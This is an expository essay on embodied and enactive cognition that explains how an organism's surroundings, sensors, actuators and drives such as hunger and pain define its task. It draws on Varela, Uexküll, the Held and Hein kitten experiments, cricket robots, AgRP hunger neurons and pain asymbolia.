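# How an organism's sensors, actuators and drives define its task: the embodied and enactive account

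## Embodied and enactive cognition, and what is meant by a task

Embodied and enactive cognition are two related families of theory in philosophy and cognitive science. They start from the living body and its interactions with its surroundings, whereas an older tradition starts from a mind that processes information about the world. On the enactive view, the problems an organism has to solve therefore depend on what kind of organism it is, and are not set by the environment alone. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett expresses this idea as a formula in which an organism's surroundings, sensors, actuators and built-in drives together specify a task. Sensors are the parts of the body that register differences in the world, and actuators are the parts that make them. Bennett calls the drives, such as hunger and pain, compulsions.

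Some bacteria swim more or less straight while the sugar around them gets more concentrated, and change direction when it gets less concentrated. Over time this brings them, on average, to where the food is. Such a cell seems to be solving a problem, and the problem depends on its metabolism. In the same water, a cell with a different metabolism would have a different problem, or none. No experimenter set the problem, and the cell has no brain in which to hold an aim. Chemistry alone doesn't define the problem either, because a map of the sugar in the water would show where there is more or less of it, but not that more is better. *Introduction: The Varieties of Enactivism* (Ward, Silverman and Villalobos, 2017) makes this point with an example from the philosopher Evan Thompson. Sucrose molecules exist whether or not anything eats them, but sucrose is food only in relation to a metabolism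 that can use it.

### From embodied to enactive cognition

For much of the later twentieth century, most cognitive scientists modeled the mind on the computer. They held that thinking consists of forming and transforming inner states that represent the world. Theorists of embodied cognition reply that the rest of the body matters too, though they disagree about how much. More cautious theorists say that the body influences what the brain works out, as when tiredness makes a distance look longer. Bolder theorists say that bodily activity can be part of the thinking itself, so that a child who counts on her fingers does some of the sum with her hands.

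Enactivists make an even stronger claim. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the founding statement of enactivism, the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that perceiving consists in guiding one's own action, and that the structures of thought grow out of recurring patterns of sensing and moving. They cite an experiment by Held and Hein on kittens raised in the dark. During the kittens' only hours of light, one group walked about, each harnessed to a small carriage that carried a kitten from the other group, so both groups saw much the same things. After a few weeks the walkers behaved normally, while the passengers bumped into objects and fell over edges. Varela and colleagues took this to support the view that animals see objects by visually guiding action rather than by extracting features from an image. The experiment supports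 the weaker conclusion that kittens apparently need to move themselves before they can use sight to get about. A defender of feature extraction can say that the brain uses the animal's own movements to calibrate the extraction.

In the book's chapter on evolution, Varela and colleagues wrote that a species "specifies its own domain of problems", which its members solve well enough to keep going, but not necessarily in the best possible way. This is the book's most important claim for the idea of a task. They also said that organism and environment specify each other, so an organism does not enter an environment that is already finished.

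Varela and colleagues had first contrasted chess with driving. A programmer can list everything that belongs to chess, including the positions, moves and turns. Nobody can do the same for a robot that has to drive through a city, because the list of things it might need to attend to, such as pedestrians, the weather and the country's driving customs, has no natural end. Something must determine what is relevant before there is a definite problem to solve. Varela and colleagues held that a living creature's own background of action determines this.

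One possible objection to the enactive account is that evolution has already set the problems an organism must solve. Colour vision, for instance, might exist to recover a physical fact about surfaces, the share of light that they reflect at each wavelength, and species would then differ only in how well they recover it. Enactivists reply that colour vision itself varies between species. Rabbits and squirrels distinguish colours along two dimensions, humans along three, and goldfish and pigeons along four. Nobody can translate a four-dimensional space of colours into a three-dimensional one without losing distinctions, so a pigeon is not simply better than a human at seeing human colours. An objector could still say that each kind of animal has its own niche and fits it as well as possible. Enactivists answer that natural selection removes what fails without picking out what is best, and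 that survival leaves much of an organism's make-up open. This is a fair answer to the claim that animals fit their niches as well as possible, but it does not yet show that the niche depends on the animal, since an animal could fit a ready-made niche just well enough to survive.

The example for that part of the argument is the honeybee, which sees ultraviolet light. Flowers have contrasting ultraviolet patterns, and the two appear to have evolved together, rather than the bees adapting to patterns that already existed. Flowers needed pollinators to notice them, and bees needed to recognise flowers from a distance, so the problem of finding flowers took shape along with the creatures that solve it. This is a favourable case, though, because flowers also evolve, unlike features of the environment such as gravity.

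A more moderate reading of mutual specification is compatible with gravity existing independently of organisms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* draws on the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, who accept that there is a physical world with its own history, in which volcanoes erupt whether or not organisms are present, but deny that this world is already an environment. Gravity matters to every middle-sized plant and animal, but what matters most to a microbe is Brownian motion, the random jostling of small bodies by the molecules around them. The same physics applies to all organisms, but their size and build determine which parts of it make a difference to them. Varela and colleagues went further and doubted that one can even say what counts as a surface without some reference to a perceiver. The idea of an organism-specific task needs only the moderate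 reading, in which sugar exists independently of the cell but its importance depends on the cell.

*The Embodied Mind* also describes a toy model called Bittorio. It is a ring of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and each cell changes its value by a fixed rule. The ring is dropped into a random soup of 0s and 1s, and when one of these hits a cell, it replaces the cell's value. Under one rule, a single hit moves the whole ring from one stable pattern to another, and a second hit in the same place moves it back, so only an odd number of hits leaves a lasting change. Under another rule, only a double hit does. The ring's rule and the way it meets the soup are enough to pick out odd sequences or pairs from the noise, although nobody programmed it to detect them.

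Bittorio is also an example of a system that can distinguish between inputs without having a problem to solve. The ring of digits has something like a sensor, and its structure determines which differences affect it. But nothing can go well or badly for the ring, since an odd sequence neither feeds nor harms it.

### Four enactive terms

Enactivists supply the missing element from biology, and they do it with a small vocabulary of their own.

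Autopoiesis, a term Varela introduced with the biologist Humberto Maturana, is a living system's continual production of its own parts and boundary. For example, a bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that holds the metabolism together, and the bacterium dies if this cycle breaks down. The term does not appear in *The Embodied Mind*, as Ward and colleagues point out, but later enactivists made it central.

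The 1991 book does use the broader notion of autonomy. A system is autonomous when its processes form a network, each depending on others in it, so that the system maintains its own identity and is subject to norms that arise from maintaining it. Sunlight affects a plant's network but is not part of it, because the plant's processes do not produce sunlight. Varela (1997) applied this idea to the organism's world, arguing that the identity an organism produces gives the point of reference for its domain of interactions.

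Sense-making is what an autonomous system does when it regulates its exchanges with its surroundings according to what they mean for its survival. The surroundings acquire valence, meaning that they are good or bad for the system and attract or repel it. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" in different ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some uses make it just another name for autonomous activity, while richer ones include care, concern and interpretation. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call their view radical enactivism, think the richer uses go too far for simple creatures. According to Ward and colleagues, Hutto and Myin accept that a bacterium's evolutionary history directs it towards things in its environment, but not that its relation to sucrose has definite content, as "aiming at" or "valuing" sucrose may suggest.

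The term affordance comes from a neighbouring school, the ecological psychology of James Gibson. An affordance is an opportunity for action that a thing offers to an animal with a particular body, as a tree affords climbing to a squirrel. Gibson held that an affordance is there to be perceived whether or not the animal attends to it. Varela and colleagues disagreed, because they held that an animal's world arises through its history of activity. On both views, an affordance concerns what an animal can do, which leaves open whether doing it would be good for the animal.

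### What "task" means here

In ordinary speech, a task can be an assignment, such as an essay set by a teacher or the can collecting that an engineer builds a robot to do. Someone other than the one doing the work decides what counts as finished. A task can also be a goal that a person has in mind, such as having bread by the evening, and can check progress against. Neither sense fits a bacterium, because nobody assigns it work and, as far as anyone can tell, it has no ideas.

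Bennett uses "task" in a less demanding sense, to mean a set of situations together with the decisions that count as correct in them. In its simplest form, the bacterium's task is to swim on when sugar is rising and turn when it is falling. A biologist can write this task down, but nobody had to assign it and the cell does not have to represent it. Several decisions may be correct in the same situation, which fits the enactive preference for behaviour that is good enough rather than optimal.

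This notion of a task is so thin that anyone can pair situations with outcomes and call the outcomes correct. If the list pairs every slope with "roll downhill", a stone performs its task perfectly. Such a list is the organism's own task only if something about the organism explains why it contains those decisions and not others. Much of Bennett's explanation relies on compulsions. The word "compulsion" suits an animal that feels hunger, but for a bacterium "hunger" is at best a loose name for its metabolism's dependence on sugar.

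The formula is Bennett's, and most enactivists do not speak of tasks. Varela and colleagues usually used the word when describing views they opposed. They complained that researchers treat cognition as problem solving in a "pregiven task domain", and they wanted to replace task-oriented design with something closer to evolutionary drift. They praised the roboticist Rodney Brooks for building machines out of layers that each connect sensing directly to action, in contrast to robots whose makers supply goals, tasks and plans. They objected to tasks in the sense of assignments. A task in Bennett's sense is close to what they called a domain of problems, though they would probably have resisted writing it out as a list of correct answers, since they felt strongly that the world of driving has no boundary.

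### How the formula came about

In *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) wanted to describe a machine that could learn from people what they consider ethical. Such a machine needs words that mean something to it, and the word "horse" is empty to a system that can connect it only with other words. They turned to enactivism because it ties meaning to a body in a particular place. They wrote that sensors and actuators are integral to cognition, and that the environment determines which actions are possible and which stimuli arrive.

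The same paper contains the other parts of the account but does not yet combine them. Bennett and Maruyama described ethical behaviour as a set of pairs, each joining a situation to an acceptable response, which already has the form of a task. They called an agent's drives "compulsions" and argued that two agents can understand each other's intentions only if their compulsions and past experiences are similar. They did not try to explain where drives come from. To approximate human experience, they represented hunger and pain as objective functions, which are formulas that score the agent's responses.

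Bennett kept the enactive account of where problems come from but left out much of the enactive account of mind. Bennett and Maruyama describe perception as symbols recorded in the states of sensors and actuators, and in a computer these are strings of bits. *The Embodied Mind* was meant to remove representation from the centre of cognitive science, and many enactivists would see the bit strings as a step back towards the computer model.

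By the end of that year he had combined these ideas into a formula consisting of surroundings, sensors and actuators, and compulsions. In 2023 he added a formal definition of an organism.

The usual alternative is reward-based agency, the picture behind reinforcement learning. An agent observes its situation, acts and receives a number, and it tries to maximise the sum of those numbers. In the textbook case, a designer decides what the agent can observe, what it can do and what earns reward. One could model the bacterium by awarding it a point for every molecule of sugar it absorbs, and the model might predict its swimming fairly well, but the modeller would have chosen the points. Bennett wants the standard to come from the organism's own make-up, and he wants it to sort decisions into correct and incorrect, whereas a reward grades them. The two descriptions are closer than this may sound,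 since Bennett and Maruyama observed that for any set of correct pairs there is some function that an agent maximises by choosing only from that set. Later in 2021, Bennett nonetheless replaced the number with a logical statement that distinguishes more desirable states of an organism's sensors, actuators and memory from less desirable ones.

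## How sensors, actuators and surroundings fix what an organism can register and do

An organism's body and surroundings limit what its task could be, even before hunger or any other drive is considered. *Enaction for QBists* (Gefter, 2024) gives the example of a single cell. Receptors on the cell detect chemicals in the water, which triggers movements of its cilia and flagella, the hairlike and whiplike structures it swims with. These movements carry the cell to a new place, where its receptors detect a different mixture of chemicals, and the process repeats. What the cell registers next therefore depends partly on how it has just moved.

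Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024), in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*, describe the loop between a robot and its world with two functions. The function h gives the sensor reading h(x) for each state x of the world, and the function f gives the next state, f(x, u), when the robot issues the motor command u in state x. For example, a robot might live in a corridor five squares long with a wall at each end. It can step left or right, and a bumper registers contact whenever it stands in an end square. This world has five states but the sensor has only two readings, so no single reading can distinguish the three middle squares from one another. Because the robot can only step left or right, no program can get it over a wall.

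The corridor also limits which readings can follow one another. If the robot touches a wall and steps away, the next reading has to be "no contact". In a corridor two squares long, the same robot with the same program would register contact at every step. In Weinstein and colleagues' terms, coupling a robot to an environment removes the sensorimotor sequences that are impossible there.

An organism that moves and keeps some trace of what it has done can distinguish situations that its sensors alone cannot. For example, a robot that counts its steps after touching the left wall can work out which of the three middle squares it is in, even though all three give the same sensor reading.

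The biologist Jakob von Uexküll's 1934 description of the tick is the classic illustration of how little an animal may register. A female tick that is ready to feed waits on a twig and lets go when butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off, reaches her. If she lands on something warm, she crawls about until she finds a spot with little hair and bores in. The colours of the forest and the singing of the birds make no difference to her, and a deer and a dog are the same to her. Real ticks also respond to other cues, including carbon dioxide. But however many cues a tick responds to, a difference that affects none of her sensors cannot affect what she does.

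Uexküll called the world as it exists for an animal its *Umwelt*. Later writers use the word more narrowly. *Scale Matters*, a paper on how animals perceive affordances, draws on a distinction between a habitat, the part of the world that matters to a typical member of a species, and an umwelt, the part that matters to one individual. A tick with damaged smell receptors would share its species' habitat but have a poorer umwelt. An organism's task, in Bennett's sense, is closer to the umwelt because it depends on that particular organism's sensors and actuators.

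### How input changes with movement

Only some sequences of movement and sensory input can occur, and these follow rules. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë base a theory of vision on these rules, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. They define them as the structure of the rules governing the sensory changes that motor actions produce. If a person's eyes turn, the image on the retina shifts and distorts. If she walks forward, it expands, and if she blinks, it goes blank. Blinking doesn't affect sound, but turning the head changes the delay between the two ears, and moving towards a sound makes it louder without changing its pitch. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) gives an example from touch, in which a fine texture produces vibrations in the skin that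 depend on how fast and in which direction the hand moves.

O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control when a sea monster scrambles the cables. The engineers no longer know what each dial and lever does, but they could still work out which signals come from the cameras and which from the robot arms by pulling levers and watching which dials change. Similarly, nothing in a nerve impulse marks it as coming from the eye or the ear, and O'Regan and Noë think the difference between seeing and hearing lies in how the impulses change with movement.

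Some of these rules depend on the sense organ and others on the thing perceived. A straight line looks the same all along its length, so when an eye moves along it, the same receptors stay stimulated, even if the fibres of the optic nerve are scrambled. A creature whose eye can move along the line could therefore register that it is straight, whatever code its brain uses.

*A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) uses a small set of equations to separate several things that researchers had been calling sensorimotor contingencies. The environment's state **e** acts on the sensor state **s**. The sensor state influences the agent's internal state **a**, such as its neural activity, and **a** drives the motor command **m**. The motor command changes the body's position and posture, **p**, which changes **e**. To find out what the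 body and surroundings determine by themselves, Buhrmann and colleagues cut the link from **a** to **m** and let the motor command vary freely. This leaves a relation *f*(**s**, **m**) = 0, which covers every pair of sensor state and motor command that can occur for that type of body in that environment. They call this relation the sensorimotor environment. Its local shape is given by the partial derivative ∂**s**/∂**m**, the rate at which the sensor state changes with the motor command while everything else stays constant.

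Once the link is restored, the agent follows particular paths through this set of pairs. Buhrmann and colleagues call the collection of those paths its sensorimotor habitat (not a habitat in the ecological sense). They compare the sensorimotor environment to a room, whose walls limit what a person can do inside but don't determine whether she meditates, lies down or exercises.

Buhrmann and colleagues also built a simulated agent that can tell wide bumps from narrow ones only by moving. It runs along a circular track with bell-shaped bumps, and its task is to settle near the peak of a narrow bump and move away from a wide one. It has one distance sensor, and only changes in the sensor's signal reach its small neural network, so an agent that stands still registers nothing. The bumps vary in height and position, so no single reading reveals the width. They tuned the network by artificial evolution.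 The best agent swung back and forth on the side of a narrow bump while creeping towards the top, but on a wide bump the swinging never got going and the agent moved off.

### The kittens

The best-known experiment on self-movement, published by Richard Held and Alan Hein in 1963, used kittens reared in the dark. The kittens spent three hours a day in the light in pairs, with one walking and the other riding. After weeks of this, Held and Hein tested them on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The walkers distinguished the two sides, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement was crucial. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) places the experiment in a longer series of studies by Held and reviews others' attempts to replicate them.

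A follow-up study ruled out the possibility that the passengers were simply timid. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. It passed the cliff test with the walking eye open and failed with the riding eye open. Held and his colleagues found a similar effect in people who looked through prisms that shifted the view to one side. Those who walked about learned to correct for the shift, but those who rode in a wheelchair did not, whether an experimenter pushed them or they controlled it themselves. The researchers inferred that the feedback has to come from the kind of movement that needs correcting, in this case walking.

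Several other laboratories found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. The most damaging attempt to repeat the kitten study tested whether the passive kittens had merely paid less attention. Some kittens watched toy cars race round a track, and others drove a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups could later discriminate depth on the visual cliff, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention could not. Bermejo and colleagues reply that the successful kittens were active in a broader sense, since they could move their heads or control the cart. That is a reasonable point about the go-cart, but watching toy cars is very different from learning to see by walking. Even the modest reading of the original experiment, that kittens have to move about before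 they can guide themselves by sight, is probably too strong.

*Where Is the Action in Perception*, a study of a touch-based device that substitutes for another sense, raises the possibility that the passengers saw exactly what the other kittens saw but had not learned to connect it with movements of their legs. This would weaken the experiment as evidence that seeing is a kind of acting. It matters much less for the idea of a task, because if a kitten sees the drop but can't connect it with its paws, the drop affects its decisions no more than if the kitten hadn't seen it.

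### The crickets

The roboticist Barbara Webb's work on crickets gives a clearer case of a body part that determines what an animal can distinguish. A female cricket has to find a singing male. His song has a pitch of about 5 kilohertz, and its wavelength of about seven centimetres is much larger than she is, so her body casts hardly any sound shadow and the song is almost equally loud on both sides of her. But an air-filled tube joins her ears, which are on her front legs. Sound reaches each eardrum from outside and, a little later, through the tube from the other side. The two waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the song's direction, so the eardrum on the male's side vibrates more strongly. Because the tube's length is fixed, this works well only near the pitch of her own species' song.

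In the 1990s Webb built a wheeled robot with two microphones and a circuit that delayed and combined their signals, as the tube connecting a cricket's ears does. A simple controller turned the robot towards whichever side responded first, and the robot found its way to a loudspeaker playing cricket song. It had no separate stage that recognised the song and then calculated its direction.

A working robot shows that a mechanism can produce the behaviour, but not that crickets use it. Neurobiologists have since found cells in the cricket's brain that respond selectively to the rhythm of the song, so recognising the song doesn't depend on the ear alone. But the physics of the tube is not in doubt. Without the tube, a song from the left and a song from the right would affect the female's ears in nearly the same way, and even a more powerful brain would have little information for telling them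 apart.

### Perceptual symbols

Bennett and Maruyama record the states of sensors and actuators as perceptual symbols, a unit they took from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. In Barsalou's theory, the basic symbols of thought are records of perceptual states, unlike words, which are arbitrary labels for what they stand for. In a computer, the smallest difference that a sensor can register is one bit. Symbols that occur at the same moment form a perceptual state, and the system stores only selected parts of such states in memory, so many states can correspond to one memory. For example, the robot in the corridor might reach the left wall twenty times, with its motors and battery in a different condition each time, and store only the contact and the direction of travel.

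Bennett and Maruyama try to explain how symbols get a meaning without anyone assigning it. They argue that if a sensor always writes its output to the same place in a computer's memory, the contents of that place don't need an interpretation, because they are the stimulus. The sound of the word "horse" is then another pattern in the sensors, and it acquires its meaning when memory links it with the sight and smell of horses. The argument is stronger for a single bit from a bumper sensor than for the word "horse". The bit is certainly a physical state, but that leaves open whether it is about the wall the bumper hit, or about anything.

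A task described in perceptual symbols assumes a particular body, because nobody can specify such a symbol without specifying the apparatus that produces it. Bennett's later concept of a vocabulary, the finite set of facts that a body and its local surroundings can make true or false, rests on the same idea. Bennett and Maruyama claim only that some neural record of physical input must exist, not that human brains store bits.

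### Causes and parts of cognition

The cricket's ear helps it find a mate. Many enactivists would go further and count the ear, the legs and even the song as parts of the cricket's cognition. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this doesn't follow, because a process can depend on something at every moment without containing it. They joke that, by the reasoning they are attacking, a pencil in a mathematician's hand thinks that 2 + 2 = 4. In their view, cognition consists of certain processes operating on states that have a meaning of their own, and as far as anyone knows these processes take place in brains. The body supplies them with input and carries out the results.

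Held's experiments cannot answer this objection. Bermejo and colleagues note that activity might merely help an organism learn to perceive, be a necessary cause of that learning, or be an inseparable part of it. If learning fails when an experiment removes movement, that shows at most that movement is a necessary cause. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026), which proposes an architecture for cognitive systems, similarly concedes that its own predictions could all come true without bearing on the enactive claim, because that claim concerns what perception is and not the mechanism that causes it.

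Enactivists reply that they define cognition as an organism's regulation of its exchanges with its surroundings, so the whole loop is what has to be explained. On their account, they aren't inferring that something is part of cognition because it affects cognition. Gefter quotes Evan Thompson, who compares looking for the mind in the brain to looking for flight in a wing. A bird needs wings to fly, but flight also takes air and movement. The reply is coherent, but it moves the disagreement to the definition of cognition, and Adams and Aizawa would reject the enactivist one.

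We can define a task without settling this dispute. Suppose one biologist counts the cricket's air tube as part of its cognition and another does not. They will still list the same situations (song to the left, song to the right, no song) and the same responses. They will also agree that a female with a blocked tube would have trouble distinguishing left from right, and that this would change her task. The definition requires only the causal claim that different sensors, actuators or surroundings would lead to different situations or responses. Bennett and Maruyama also hold that surroundings store information, in writing for example, and that cognition therefore extends into them, but the definition would hold even if they were wrong about that.

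The two biologists do have to agree on where the body stops. If they place the boundary at the eardrums, the tube is part of the sensor. If they place it at the auditory nerve, the tube belongs with everything else that determines what the nerve receives. Buhrmann and colleagues treat such boundaries as conventions, provided that the modeller keeps to the one chosen. *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science* (2025) treats this as a more serious problem. It argues that the usual equations for an agent and its environment make it hard to separate the body from the surroundings, and so hard to put the same agent into a different environment and see what changes. Bennett's formula has some of this difficulty too, because it lists surroundings separately from sensors and actuators. The difficulty hardly matters for a robot with a bumper, but it does for a spider, whose web could be listed either with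 its surroundings or with its sensors and actuators.

### What a body leaves open

Animals that could use the same cues don't always do so. Pak (2025), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies and The Sensorimotor Approach to Cognition*, reports that humans, macaques and lemurs separate objects from their background by using the breaks that appear at the edges of surfaces as the image moves across the eye. Treeshrews and rats could in principle use the same breaks, but they rely on texture. Pak also describes an experiment on how bees steer through a gap. A bee's eyes and wings would allow it to balance the contrast reaching each eye or to respond to the way edges spread apart as they approach. To find out which method bees use, Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues flew them down a corridor with vertical markers on both walls. When the experimenters changed the spacing of the markers while controlling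 for overall contrast, the bees' paths still changed, which suggested that they were responding to the edges.

Knowing which cue an animal uses doesn't show what would count as using it well. Buhrmann and colleagues describe a person holding a sponge between finger and thumb. She can judge its softness by squeezing until it resists and noticing how far her fingers have moved, or by squeezing a fixed distance and noticing the pressure. Stroking the surface lightly won't work, but only because she wants to know how soft the sponge is. It might be a good way to find out whether the sponge is wet.

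O'Regan and Noë make the same point with a missile. Its guidance system has mastered the relevant contingencies if it keeps the target aircraft in its sights as both turn. The same system installed in a fairground ride might need to lunge and brake in ways that would ruin a missile. They conclude that mastery makes sense only relative to a system's purpose in its usual setting.

In Buhrmann and colleagues' scheme, body and surroundings are enough to define the sensorimotor environment. They had to add a task to pick out the movements that contribute to a goal, and norms to rank some ways of moving above others. They took both as given, and said that the scheme would work equally well whether norms come from feedback mechanisms, evolutionary history or enactive sense-making. The tick's body does not supply norms either. When the butyric acid reaches her, her legs let her hold on to the twig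 or let go, and nothing about her legs or her sense of smell makes letting go correct.

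## How hunger, pain and other drives work as compulsions

A tick that never feeds will eventually starve, so it matters to her whether she lets go of the twig when a mammal passes. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general account of such needs in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He called a bodily quantity an essential variable if the organism can survive only while that quantity stays within certain limits. One example is blood sugar, which is roughly 4 to 5.5 millimoles per litre in a healthy person after a night without food. Below about 3, the person may become confused, and well below that they may have a seizure or die.

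Behaviour helps keep essential variables within their limits through a feedback loop. A deficit or an excess produces a signal, the signal leads to an action, and the action brings relief, which ends the signal. For example, when a lizard basking on a rock gets too warm, temperature-sensitive cells in its body respond, the lizard moves into the shade, its body cools and the cells' response dies down.

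Ashby also considered what happens when the usual action fails. He built the homeostat, a machine made of four linked units, each with a moving needle. If a needle moved outside its limits, a switch changed that unit's settings at random, and the changes continued until all the needles stayed near the middle. The homeostat could reach a stable arrangement that nobody had designed into it, although Ashby had chosen the limits.

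### Need, signal, feeling and behaviour

"Hunger" can mean a shortage of energy, the hormones and nerve activity that register the shortage, an unpleasant feeling, or looking for food and eating it. These usually occur together, so writers can easily switch between these meanings without noticing. "Compulsion" is ambiguous in the same way. Bennett and Maruyama give "objective functions or feelings of pleasure or pain" as examples, so their term covers both a scoring formula and an experience.

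A drive can respond to something other than the need it serves. The body needs oxygen, but the urge to breathe depends mostly on the build-up of carbon dioxide. A person breathing pure nitrogen still exhales carbon dioxide normally, and so feels little discomfort before passing out from lack of oxygen. The urge usually works because carbon dioxide builds up whenever someone stops breathing in ordinary air.

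The most useful reading of "compulsion" is a signal together with its control over behaviour. Reading it as the behaviour, the feeling or the need instead would change how we define an organism's task. If the compulsion were the behaviour, an animal could never make a mistake, because whatever it did would count as what it was impelled to do. If it were the feeling, bacteria would probably have no compulsions, and Bennett's formula would not apply to them. If it were the need alone, we would still have to explain how the need affects what the animal does.

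### Hunger neurons in mice

Biologists have studied this kind of signal closely in AgRP neurons, a small group of cells at the base of the mouse brain. The neurons are named after agouti-related protein, one of the substances they release. Fasting makes them more active. When experimenters activate them artificially, mice eat voraciously even if they have already eaten their fill and don't need food.

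AgRP neurons do not account for all of hunger. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (2025) notes that destroying them in adult mice reduced eating in some experiments but not in others. Their activity also doesn't always lead to eating. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* (2015) reports recordings from single cells in mice with unlimited food. The firing of probable AgRP neurons rose between morning and afternoon, when mice eat very little.

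In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley and colleagues (2015) tested whether mice treat the activity of AgRP neurons itself as good or bad. Mice came to avoid cues paired with activating the neurons, and to prefer flavours and places paired with silencing them. Activating neurons that promote thirst also produced avoidance. Betley and colleagues inferred that the activity has negative valence, and that animals learn to prefer whatever reduces it. The experiments show that the activity can steer an animal's later choices, but not that a mouse feels hunger as a person does.

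Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded AgRP neurons in awake, moving mice. They made the neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when the cells fire, and measured the glow through an optical fibre in the brain. To check that the method worked, they injected mice with ghrelin, a hormone that promotes eating. The glow increased by 71% within five minutes, although the injection had not reduced the mice's energy stores.

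The researchers then gave a pellet of chow to ten mice that had fasted overnight. Most of the fall in activity took place within seconds, although the researchers had expected a gradual fall as the mice ate. After five minutes the glow was 37% lower, and on average 96% of the change came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had little effect. In mice that had free access to food, chow made no clear difference, but peanut butter reduced activity by 24%. The mice responded to chow in their first test, so they did not need training.

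These results count against the idea that hunger simply measures an energy deficit, since a pellet on the cage floor has not yet given the mouse any energy. When Chen and colleagues took the chow away after two minutes, AgRP activity climbed back, though much more slowly than it had fallen. They concluded that the neurons combine information about the body's present state with a forecast of the coming meal.

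Conversely, the prospect of a future fast seems to activate AgRP neurons rapidly, according to *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, a 2025 preprint. The preprint also identifies cells that excite AgRP neurons and become much less active within seconds when a fasted mouse gets food. These cells gradually recover, but AgRP activity stays low for at least tens of minutes after the mouse has eaten, so something else must keep it low. Signals from nutrients in the gut are part of the explanation.

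Chen and colleagues suggested that AgRP neurons mainly drive the search for food, which can stop once the animal has found some. This doesn't readily explain why artificially activating the same neurons also makes mice eat. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016) offers one explanation. When experimenters activated AgRP neurons and stopped before food arrived, the mice still ate more, and they came to prefer foods that had followed the activation. After a single trial, they would later overeat such a food. On this account, activity in these neurons makes food more attractive even after the activity ends.

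Betley and colleagues attributed the learning to relief from something unpleasant, whereas the 2016 experiments point to attraction. Both explanations could be partly right, since one set of results concerns the activity while it lasts and the other concerns its after-effects. Thirst may work differently. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* argues that animals drink because drinking ends an unpleasant signal. If so, bodily needs do not all become compulsions through the same mechanism.

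More recent work supports the idea that hunger changes how an animal responds to food once it finds it. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) found that AgRP neurons strengthen the response to food of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, without directly causing its release. The neurons reduce the inhibition of dopamine cells, which then respond more strongly when the mouse encounters food. Hunger-driven eating depended on dopamine signalling during those encounters. This makes the attraction account more plausible, but it doesn't rule out that hunger is also unpleasant.

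Defining a mouse's task as lowering AgRP activity would be a mistake, because the activity can fall within minutes without a meal. Chen and colleagues gave fasted mice a container of peanut butter that they could see and smell but not eat. Activity fell by 39% within two minutes, so a mouse would have succeeded at that task by sitting beside the container. When they hid the peanut butter under the cage, so that the mice could only smell it, the fall was smaller and had disappeared by eight minutes. AgRP activity is a better guide to the need for food over a longer period.

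### Pain that is absent and pain that does not impel

Pain serves the need to protect the body's tissues. A few people are born unable to feel it. In 2006 the geneticists James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described six people from families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. They carried mutations in a gene for a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to fire. All six had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in early childhood. The study began with a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died after jumping off a roof, before the researchers could examine him.

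A warning cannot fully replace pain, because people can ignore it or switch it off. The surgeon Paul Brand worked with leprosy patients whose hands and feet were numb from nerve damage. He and his colleagues built gloves with pressure sensors that set off a warning. When patients ignored the warnings, the team tried electric shocks to a part of the body that still had feeling, but patients switched the system off when it got in the way of something they wanted to do.

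In *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, Edelman (2022) thinks the felt part of pain adds something to the information pain carries, because a creature in pain has to try to do something about it. He gives the example of a person playing a video game. The screen shows the character's remaining energy, but the player can ignore it because it has little to do with his own body. If the display were wired to his vital organs, losing points would hurt him.

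Patients with pain asymbolia seem to be an exception. This rare condition follows brain damage, often to the insula. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who could recognise painful stimuli but did not pull away from them. Some smiled or laughed during the tests. The patients also failed to react to threatening gestures. On the usual interpretation, they feel pain but do not mind it. Unlike people with congenital insensitivity, who lack the pain signal, people with asymbolia have the signal and apparently a feeling, but neither motivates them to protect themselves.

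The evidence for asymbolia comes from a small number of patients, most of whom had had strokes. A patient may also use the word "pain" for a sensation that lacks part of what other people mean by it. Still, the two conditions show why a compulsion needs both a signal and that signal's effect on behaviour. People with either condition still need an intact body, which is one reason to doubt that compulsions alone can determine which decisions are correct.

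### Pains and hungers as commands

The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What the Body Commands* (2015) that a pain is a command to protect part of the body, just as hunger is a command to eat and thirst a command to drink. Many philosophers have thought that pain represents damage. Klein's view fits a sprained ankle rather well. The ankle keeps hurting for days after the accident, and it hurts more when the person puts weight on it, even if the weight does no further damage. The pain would often be misleading if it were a report of damage, but a command to keep weight off the ankle makes sense for as long as the ankle is healing.

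The word "command" is partly a metaphor, since there is no speaker inside the body. Klein and the philosopher Manolo Martínez later explained the idea in terms of signals. Roughly, a signal is more like a command than a report if it is more closely connected to a particular response than to a particular cause. Pain has causes as different as cuts, burns and infections, but the useful response to all of them is to protect the affected part.

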